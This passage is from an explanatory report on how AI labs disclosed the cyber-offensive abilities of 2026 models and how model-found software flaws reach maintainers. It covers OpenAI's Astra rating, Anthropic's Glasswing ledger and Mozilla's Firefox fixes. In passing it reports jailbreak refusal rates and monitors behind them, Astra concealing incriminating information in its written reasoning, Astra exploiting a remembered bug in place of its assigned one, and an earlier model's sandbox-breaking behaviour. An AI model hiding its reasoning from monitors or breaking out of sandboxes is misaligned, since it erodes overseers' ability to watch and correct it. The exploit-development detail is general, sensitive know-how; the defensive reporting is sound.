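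OpenAI had previously said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold and that it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined that day to give a date for the broader release. The rollout began on 3 September, when OpenAI also published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

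Software makers therefore had 27 days between the first public warning and the start of release, but only two days between OpenAI's description of what Astra had done and the start of release. A browser maker could have used the August warning to add staff or fix old bugs, but would not have known from it that the model could break out of a browser's sandbox.

Most customers did not get the abilities behind Astra's rating. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI gave advanced cyber features first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. The restriction depends on the safeguards working. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks,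 which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra on its own refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other filters and monitors are meant to catch some of what the model lets through.

### The evidence OpenAI published

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest setting. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web page code, and awards credit for each step towards control of the program. The score was among the least informative in the announcement because, as OpenAI warned, Astra may have remembered old flaws from its training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead.

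OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days that were not among the 20 flaws. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks with no credit for partial progress, it scored only 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Readers can learn little from either this score or the perfect one without knowing what each test rewards.

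The expert-led tests come closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The specialists could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of a browser's sandbox. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which it did successfully after another 12 hours. In a separate test Astra found flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

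These results are serious but do not quite match the definition. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. The operating system exploit was also local, so the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. OpenAI may have had further evidence, and success on two such difficult targets makes success on others likely, but the company still used its own judgement in going from the published cases to "many".

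The three notices differed greatly in what they told readers.

| Content | 7 August warning | 1 September announcement | 3 September system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | None | ExploitBench score and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol | Results on six sets of cyber tests |
| Test conditions | None | Brief descriptions | Tools, time taken, role of the experts, possible memorisation |
| Examples of flaws | None | Two zero-days and two exploit chains, products unnamed | The same cases in more detail; product names and methods withheld |
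| Safeguards | Pauses, isolation, monitoring | Refusal rate, monitoring, restricted access | Each layer of protection; details useful to attackers withheld |
| Outside cyber testers' findings | Testing promised | None | Results from Irregular |
| Who was told first | Not stated | Not stated for the capability; reports on two zero-days under way | Affected maintainers, about individual flaws |

Only the system card, of the three, would let an outside expert begin to judge the claim. OpenAI revised it several times in September and recorded the changes at the top. One revision, on the model's general behaviour, added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

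### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the tests, ran most of them and judged the results. The framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so committed the company to little. The test for release is still whether OpenAI judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

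A company that grades its own models could err in either direction. It might avoid the Critical label because it brings delays and expense, or welcome it because it advertises a powerful product. Rules alone do not remove the problem. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that determining that a new model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

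Publicity was probably not OpenAI's only motive, although the August warning gives that suspicion some support because it made an alarming claim and offered nothing that an outsider could check. OpenAI reported that the new security requirements had caused great expense and delay, which a pure publicity exercise would hardly have needed, and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It also published findings that do not help to sell the model, including that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. The reported expense and delay are weaker evidence than they seem, since the Hugging Face break-in would have forced some of them anyway and outsiders cannot audit the figures.

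Outside testing offers a better check, and Irregular's tests confirmed a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. On long attack scenarios, its average success rate rose by 32 percentage points to 59%.

Irregular did not confirm the Critical rating, however. In its tests, Astra breached no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, while OpenAI's own experts reported success against a hardened browser and operating system. Both findings can be true if the testers defined "hardened" differently or gave the model different amounts of time and computing power. So on release day, the evidence for the most important part of the definition came from OpenAI.

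In December, Astra succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range. This added support for the other route to Critical, carrying out an attack from a stated goal, though nobody was defending the network. The zero-days may eventually provide another check, because outsiders can examine how serious they were once the maintainers have fixed them and published CVE records. Outsiders would also need a way to link each record to OpenAI's claim, such as the hashes that Anthropic publishes for its own findings.

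### What a detailed notice gives away

A warning could also help attackers and competitors by showing them what is possible. OpenAI's system card reports that a model with source code, debuggers and several dozen assistants can produce a browser exploit in about a day and a half. From those details, a rival laboratory can also estimate how much effort to make before giving up.

OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their exact configurations and how the exploits worked, which protects users who have not yet received a fix. This does not hide the general method, but any competent team would probably try source code and standard tools first, and most attackers lack a model as capable as Astra. By September, attackers also had other reasons to believe that such models were possible, since AISI had been publishing results on Claude Mythos Preview since April. The announcement therefore probably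 gave attackers little additional help.

A public notice that a Critical model is on sale can help a rival justify releasing its own. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully increase and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy also lets the company consider the risk that other developers' models already pose. A full account of the safeguards limits this effect because it gives the rival a standard of protection to meet.

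Publication also helps defenders. On 4 September, ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026) passed OpenAI's finding on to organisations in Thailand and urged them to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. This would have been difficult without a public notice, because ThaiCERT is outside the small group of companies and governments that usually hear first. But it could pass on little beyond a reason to worry and to patch faster.

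Browser and operating system makers could have used much more detail, and sooner. OpenAI could have shown them its evidence privately in August without informing attackers, but it did not say in its August warning or September announcement whether it had.

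## How a bug found by a model reaches the people who can fix it

OpenAI described what Astra could do without naming the products it had broken into, and the maintainers of those products received private reports of the individual flaws. Before a report is sent, someone must check that the flaw is real, write it up and find the right person to send it to. In 2026 models found possible flaws much faster than people could do this work, and maintainers fell further behind in writing fixes. For the open-source software it scans, Anthropic publishes a count for each stage of the process, which helps show where reports pile up.

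### From candidate to advisory

Anthropic runs Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models over the code of open-source projects. Each distinct crash a model causes, and each hypothesis it generates about a weakness, counts as a candidate. One early finding was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity and, for example, run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Many other candidates are less serious, and some are wrong.

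Anthropic sends candidate bugs to one of six outside security firms for triage, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The firm reproduces the fault, decides whether it is a real vulnerability, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Critical and high-severity flaws take priority. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

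Anthropic counts a finding as acknowledged once a maintainer responds in any way, and as patched once the project releases a fix. The maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. They may request a CVE record, publish a GitHub Security Advisory (a notice on the code-sharing site GitHub), or do both. Some fix the flaw without announcing it. The wolfSSL flaw was patched and recorded as CVE-2026-5194.

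The table compares the dashboard's figures for 2 November with those that Anthropic (2026) gave when it launched the dashboard on 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
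| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6.1% of those reported) | 629 (12.4%) |

These figures cover only the code that Anthropic scanned itself. Its partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That number comes from a survey of some of the partners.

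The steepest drop is between candidates and reviews. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reported more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November, Anthropic had nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

### Why none of the ratios is a success rate

The firms started with the findings that looked most severe rather than a random sample, so 94.2% is not the overall accuracy of Anthropic's models, and nobody knows how many of the other 31,590 candidates are real. The 94.2% also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

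Some findings go straight to maintainers without outside review, so the 5,087 reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. Only 1,862 findings had gone through outside review and then been reported to a maintainer. That leaves up to about 4,100 that an outside firm had confirmed but nobody had reported by that route. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real bugs it has not had the capacity to report.

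The 12.4% patch rate understates the share of bugs that will eventually be fixed, because maintainers have had little time to deal with recent reports and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes. It also overstates how safe users are, because Anthropic counts a bug as patched once the project releases a fix, before the patch gap has closed.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, gave the short time since the company's reports as one reason for the small number of patches. By 2 November, every report in the May total was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of them, and some of the patches must have been for later reports. The true figure could be somewhat higher if the May total contained duplicates. Still, lack of time explains much less of the shortfall than it did in May.

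According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three totals fell between the October and November updates because many of the findings Anthropic had reported duplicated one another. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) put the number of unreviewed reports at about 5,000 in early October, while the November dashboard shows 3,225 direct reports. If both figures count the same thing, Anthropic removed at least a third of the reports. With all 5,000 still in the total, the November patch rate would have been about 9% instead of 12.4%, so part of the apparent progress since May may come from removing duplicates. The May figures also covered only Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models.

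Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that something in the data looked "fishy". He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The duplicates partly support him, since counting one bug several times makes the patch rate look worse than it is. But they explain only a small part of the gap between the number of bugs found and the number fixed.

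The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Some of the later reports may have been too new to have an answer, but Anthropic also links the figure to the growing number of reports maintainers receive.

### Disagreements over severity

A model and a software maintainer may agree that a flaw is real but disagree about how urgent it is. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

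The outside firms agreed with Claude far more often. On the November dashboard, the firm's rating matched Claude's exactly in 88% of 1,868 cases. When Claude had rated a finding critical or high, the firm also chose one of those two ratings 96% of the time. In May, reviewers had done so for only 69% of the valid findings they checked. Selection probably explains part of the difference. The November comparison covers only findings that had reached Anthropic's public ledger, and a finding that a firm downgrades is less likely to get there because it loses priority for reporting.

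Maintainers may rate flaws lower because they know how people use their software, or because a low rating justifies postponing the work. The ratings alone don't show which reason applies. But the reports rated most severe go out first, so an inflated rating can put a minor flaw ahead of a dangerous one in a queue of thousands.

### What a hash proves about a secret finding

Anthropic keeps a ledger with one hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once a report is public, outsiders can check it against its hash. Anthropic computes the hashes with SHA-3-512, a function that turns a document of any length into a string of 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. Changing even one character of the document produces a completely different string.

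Each hashed document lists the project, the exact version and location of the faulty code, and the type of bug. It also contains a description, technical details, steps to reproduce the bug, the severity ratings known at the time, and a separate hash of the proof-of-concept file.

Suppose Anthropic finds the use-after-free in Heron, the hypothetical browser, publishes a hash of its write-up in March and releases the document in August. If the document's hash matches the one from March, Anthropic had that exact text in March and cannot have filled in the details after another researcher published the bug. An attacker who sees the hash in March learns nothing useful, because confirming even a correct guess that it concerns a use-after-free in Heron would require reproducing every character of the document.

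A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is real, since anyone can hash a mistaken report. It also does not prove that a model found the flaw without human help, that Anthropic told the maintainers, or that the date printed beside the hash is correct. Anthropic takes that date from its own records and warns that the date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. To confirm the timing, an outsider needs a dated copy of the ledger from someone other than Anthropic. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so even dated copies could have confirmed the timing of many findings only to within months.

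Readers cannot tell from the ledger what Anthropic left off it. In June VulnCheck noticed that the only CVE record named in Anthropic's first report on Mythos Preview was missing from the ledger, though it appears among the CVE records on the November dashboard. A dishonest company could also publish hashes for hundreds of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by keeping every hash on the ledger, including those for withdrawn and duplicate entries, so readers can at least see how many claims it has dropped.

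Counts of those entries can mislead because a withdrawn entry doesn't always mean an invalid finding. When Anthropic edits the details of a finding, the edited document has a new hash and needs a new entry, so Anthropic marks the old entry as withdrawn. In September, Garrity found 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of reviewed findings were valid. He also objected that the dashboard's total of 421 patched findings was more than twice the number in the ledger. Some of the missing patches may have been for findings whose details were still secret, but outsiders could not check this. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

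### Checked reports and unchecked ones

Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that each report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed". It promises to label reports that come from AI and to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. Yet 63% of the findings it had reported by November went directly to maintainers, labeled with a warning that they "may contain false positives".

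The policy's "generally" allows exceptions, and a maintainer who asks for unchecked findings has agreed to the extra work. In May the dashboard described all direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request. The November version drops that phrase and says direct reporting "also happens" when maintainers ask for it, so it is no longer clear that every recipient had asked. Anthropic's staff may also have checked some of these reports, because the dashboard says only that they did not get "the same independent check" that the outside firms make. Separate counts of requested reports and of reports reviewed by Anthropic's staff would show how far practice departs from the policy.

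Bug reports from a model can be good even when no person has checked them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test of an early version of OSS Scanner, a service that sends a project the model's findings without human review. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 findings rated critical or high. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's normal process. Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or each other, and one was invalid.

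Mythos Preview did worse on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where it produced five findings. According to Garrity's summary of an account by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, three were false positives, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to give an error rate, but they show that results for one project can be worse than the average over many.

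OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, handles consent better than the direct reports do. Maintainers must apply to join, and they can pause the reports or leave. They can also specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. Unvalidated findings carry no publication deadline. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as an optional fast track for projects that already keep up with verified critical and high-severity reports, so it offers little to the projects that are furthest behind.

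### How OpenAI and Google send their findings

OpenAI's policy covers machine-found flaws as well as those that staff come across while using other companies' software. One of OpenAI's own security engineers must review every report of a machine-found flaw, a rule that is hard to reconcile with the company's listed principle of "high scale and low friction." If its models find flaws as quickly as Anthropic's do, OpenAI must hire many more reviewers, leave findings unsent or relax the rule. Its 2025 announcement did not include the number of findings or reports, so outsiders could not tell how close it was to that choice.

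Google's Project Zero is more selective. It reports only severe bugs with a demonstrated effect on security, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). It expects its reports to be readable and reproducible, and to show that an attacker can reach the flaw and what harm would follow. It accepts that vendors may reasonably treat reports below that standard differently. A vendor with a long queue of reports can therefore take one from Project Zero seriously without first repeating all the analysis.

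Even so, the team now finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year. It has concluded that negotiating with vendors over individual bugs is becoming unmanageable, and has replaced most of those negotiations with a fixed publication deadline. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, adds a negotiation over pace. A fixed deadline is less work for the finder and treats every vendor alike. Negotiation suits a project with two volunteers, but Anthropic's staff may have to negotiate with hundreds of projects.

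### The people who receive the reports

Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open-source project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. He said that some projects now receive hundreds at once, and estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of work. At that rate, a hundred reports take five to twenty weeks of full-time work, before anyone has written a fix. Many of the people doing this work are volunteers with other jobs.

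At first, maintainers complained mainly about the quality of AI-generated reports. A model can write a confident, detailed report of a flaw that does not exist, and a maintainer has to read the code to check it. Cash rewards for bugs, known as bounties, encouraged people to submit such reports in bulk. Stenberg closed curl's bounty scheme after the project was flooded with them, and other projects banned contributors who sent bad AI-generated reports.

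The reports then improved. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that early AI reports had been "appalling". He said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit is especially quick to check. Maintainers wasted less time on false reports as quality improved, but their total work fell little. They can just close a false report, but a true one needs a fix, a test, a release and perhaps an advisory.

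*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes an April message from Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Anthropic acknowledged in its May update that some maintainers had asked it to slow down so that they could design patches. The average critical or high-severity bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix. By November Anthropic had reported an average of about 7.5 findings per project. A project that spent two weeks on each, one at a time, would need about 15 weeks, and it would keep receiving reports from other finders during that time.

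Several finders may also report the same bug. Garrity identified 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In each case, Anthropic asked someone to investigate a problem that no longer existed. Such overlap should become more common as more people search the same code with similar models.

### The backlog in the public databases

Public vulnerability databases have also run short of staff time. A CVE record may contain little more than the fact that a flaw exists in a certain product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has traditionally added severity scores and standardised lists of affected products in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Security teams use this information to decide what to patch first, often through software that reads it automatically.

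On 15 April 2026 NIST confirmed that it would no longer analyse every record of a software flaw. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure from disclose.io, reported that NIST moved about 29,000 older records into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST now gives priority to flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government classes as critical, and to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The visible backlog fell from more than 33,000 records to about 4,000, though nobody had analysed the records removed from it.

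NIST blamed the cutback on a 263% rise in submissions since 2020. Most of that rise came before the models of 2026, and the cutback came eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the new models are very unlikely to have caused it. But they have made its effects worse. The number of CVE records roughly doubled in 2026, and those outside the priority groups may now reach users without an independent severity score. An administrator at a small clinic, faced with forty new records for a program that no federal agency uses, has to rely on the vendor's rating or decide alone which bugs to fix first.

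Some vendors are instead reducing the number of records. In July *Policy Pulse* reported that Cisco had begun grouping related bugs under a single "umbrella" CVE record, scored by the most severe one. This gives administrators fewer entries to read but hides how many flaws an update fixes. It also conflicts with guidance that agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands issued that month, which asks vendors to assign a CVE record even to bugs they find themselves.

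### What would help

Sending reports more slowly relieves maintainers but leaves confirmed flaws unfixed for longer. While a flaw waits in Anthropic's queue, the company and perhaps one of its security firms know about it, but the people who could fix it do not. Waiting was reasonable when nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) quotes the company as saying in November that this assumption no longer holds. Delay is therefore easier to justify for minor flaws than for exploitable ones in internet-facing programs. Anthropic already sends the severe findings first, though the disagreement over ratings makes that ordering less reliable.

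Supplying a patch with the report saves the maintainer some work. Anthropic includes a candidate patch where its tools produce one, labels its origin and offers to help turn it into a proper fix. A maintainer must still check that the patch removes the cause of the flaw and does not break programs that depend on the old behaviour. Some evidence suggests that writing the patch is not the main delay. Anthropic reported that business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, at a time when open-source maintainers had patched 97. It attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The businesses' flaws may also have been easier to fix, so the comparison is rough.

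Money could buy more of the maintainers' time, but most of what Anthropic has offered is credit for using its models. Project Glasswing began with $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security work, according to *Policy Pulse*. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic put another $35 million of credits into a Defender Advantage Fund, which supports patching, automation and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $4 million would pay for 40,000 hours, nearly enough to review all 5,087 reports at eight hours each, but would leave nothing for writing fixes. The cost is small for a leading AI developer. Finding suitable people is harder, because only one or two may understand an old library well enough to change it safely, and they may not want to leave their jobs.

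The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to find flaws are likely to fail if they ignore a project's ability to respond. It recommends funding organisations that already support open-source work, such as the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund. Unlike grants from each AI developer, this would spare maintainers from dealing separately with every company whose model finds bugs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers under growing pressure will eventually "burn out and give up". Funding would not bring quick relief, because a new contributor needs time to learn a codebase before replacing one who has left.

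Free scanning helps most when the maintainers control it. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a service that the foundation's staff built for one project and then offered to any Apache project. A light AI model does the high-volume filtering, which keeps down the cost of using stronger models. The staff know the projects and can adjust the scans to suit them, whereas an outside finder first has to learn each project's rules. Most small projects have no such foundation, so their maintainers would have to run the scans themselves or rely on outsiders to report bugs.

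## What operating system and browser makers receive before a model's release

An AI developer can give a software maker early access to a model, before attackers have anything comparable, so that the maker can search its own code for vulnerabilities rather than wait for outsiders to report them. This access also discloses the model's capabilities, because the maker sees directly what the model can do to its product. The developer keeps the model's weights, so it can still monitor use and withdraw access.

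Suppose the maker of Heron, the hypothetical browser, gets access in April and attackers get a comparable model in September. Heron's engineers have five months to find the use-after-free and other flaws like it, write patches and get users to install them. Any flaw they find but don't fix in time is just as useful to attackers, so early access helps most when a vendor has enough staff to fix the flaws it finds.

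Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had the staff for its work with Anthropic. That work is unusually well documented because both organisations published accounts and Mozilla grouped its fixes by how it had found the flaws.

### Anthropic's first search of Firefox

The Firefox work began as a test of a model. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly solved CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wanted a harder test. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, describe collecting old Firefox flaws and asking the newer Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce them. It reproduced a high percentage of them. But those flaws might have been in its training data, so they next asked it to find new ones in the current version of Firefox.

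The researchers started with the JavaScript engine, the part of Firefox that runs web page code. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free bug. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, and two colleagues checked it again. They then filed a report in Mozilla's bug tracker, with a description and a patch that Claude wrote and they validated. While they were checking and reporting this bug, Claude found fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the browser.

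Three people could not keep up with checking each crash by hand. A Mozilla researcher got in touch and, after seeing a few more validated reports, encouraged Anthropic to submit all its crashes in bulk, even those that might be unrelated to security. The reports included minimal test cases, so Mozilla's staff could reproduce each problem quickly. Its engineers began adding fixes within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*.

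Over two weeks, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. The other 90 were ordinary bugs. Some were the kind found by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash, but Claude also found types of logic error that fuzzing had missed. Mozilla shipped most of the fixes in Firefox 148.

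About 80% of the reports described no vulnerability. Mozilla had asked for the reports and could sort through them, but the same number could overwhelm a project with two volunteers.

Ben Asher and colleagues also asked Claude to turn the flaws into working attacks. Claude succeeded in two cases across several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Those two exploits worked only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox. The researchers concluded that defenders had an advantage while models were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but did not expect that advantage to last. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had linked several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a machine.

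### The 271 fixes in Firefox 150

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the search system Mozilla built on top of its fuzzing tools after fixing the first set of bugs. The system prompts a model with the claim that a particular file contains a bug and instructions to find it and build a test case. Running the test case shows whether the suspected bug is real, which removes most of the plausible but false reports that had made earlier experiments impractical. Other parts of the system discard duplicates and track each bug until a fix ships.

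Mozilla began with Opus 4.6, which was already public. When Anthropic provided an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla could put it straight into the system it was already using with Opus 4.6.

| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Vulnerabilities found | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
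| Rated lower | 8 | 91 |

The number of vulnerabilities found rose twelvefold, while the share rated high barely changed. Anthropic cites the increase as evidence of how much better the new model was. But Mozilla had also taken over the search and improved its methods, and it credits both the model and the methods. Nobody has published a run of Opus 4.6 with the same system and effort, so the new model's contribution is unknown.

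Mozilla's figures allow a rough estimate of how many fixes Mythos Preview led to. Firefox received 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. Outsiders reported 41 of the April flaws. Another 271 were found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for about 308 of the 423 fixes, or 73%.

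Mozilla's staff rate a bug high if it shows certain symptoms, such as a use-after-free, and normal browsing could trigger it. They generally do not build exploits to confirm that a bug can be used in an attack, because they would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. A high rating therefore does not mean that Mozilla had seen a working attack. Most of these flaws would also give an attacker only one link in an exploit chain.

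Mozilla's own search gave it direct evidence that one of Firefox's defences worked, which no bug report would have contained. Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by altering prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla had locked the prototypes in the browser's privileged part. The search logs showed that the models tried this route many times and failed.

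The fixes took long days and code from more than 100 people. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* nevertheless argued that defenders could now win "decisively". Every bug the model found was one an elite human researcher could have found, and Mozilla reasoned that a program designed for people to understand contains a finite number of such bugs. Cheap searches would then remove the attacker's old advantage of needing only one flaw the defenders had missed.

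Firefox still had flaws left to find in November. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said that each round with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox that autumn, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Some of these may have been in new code. Even so, one round of early access does not protect a browser against the next model or against another company's.

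### Project Glasswing

Anthropic extended early access to a larger group on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. The project's founding members included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which make operating systems and browsers, and the Linux Foundation. The others were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network company Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

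Members could use the model only for defensive work, such as searching their own products and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic covered this work with usage credits at first, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Members agreed to share lessons with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

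Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted to develop safeguards to block the most dangerous uses of such a model. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. About a week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards (Reuters, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026).

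Fable 5 blocked cyber work that could serve attackers as well as defenders, so its release did not give the public Mythos-level hacking capabilities. But a vendor that had read the June statement could reasonably have expected more than a week before the public could use such a model. The founding members had about nine weeks between the April announcement and the release, plus whatever time they had already spent with the model.

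### Counting patches at Microsoft, Google and Apple

After the first month, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic and security services, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and judged that the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers.

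The total of ten thousand combines ratings from dozens of companies that judge severity differently, so it gives at best a rough idea of how much danger they removed. Cloudflare rated 20% of its bugs high or critical, while Mozilla rated 66% of its 271 vulnerabilities high. Differences in the software may explain some of that gap, but Mozilla's practice of rating by symptoms probably contributes too.

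Anthropic said at launch that Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, which would include Windows, Apple's systems and Chrome. Its May update gives no vulnerability count for any of the three. For Microsoft, it gives only a forecast that the number of new patches would "continue trending larger for some time".

That forecast proved correct, since Microsoft's November update was far larger than its record July one. But other causes could explain all or part of the rise. Independent researchers were searching Windows with AI models that anyone could buy, and Microsoft could also have improved its own tools or cleared old reports. A rise in Chrome fixes would be as ambiguous, because Google has its own AI bug finder, Big Sleep. The same caution applies to Palo Alto Networks, which included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release.

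Vendors could settle much of this by publishing how they found each flaw, as Mozilla did for its April total. Comparing similar companies inside and outside the project would also help. Without either, the strongest evidence that early access itself led to many more fixes comes from Firefox. Mozilla was not a founding member of the project, and Anthropic lists the Firefox result among those of outside testers.

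### Why members kept quiet, and why Anthropic relaxed the rules

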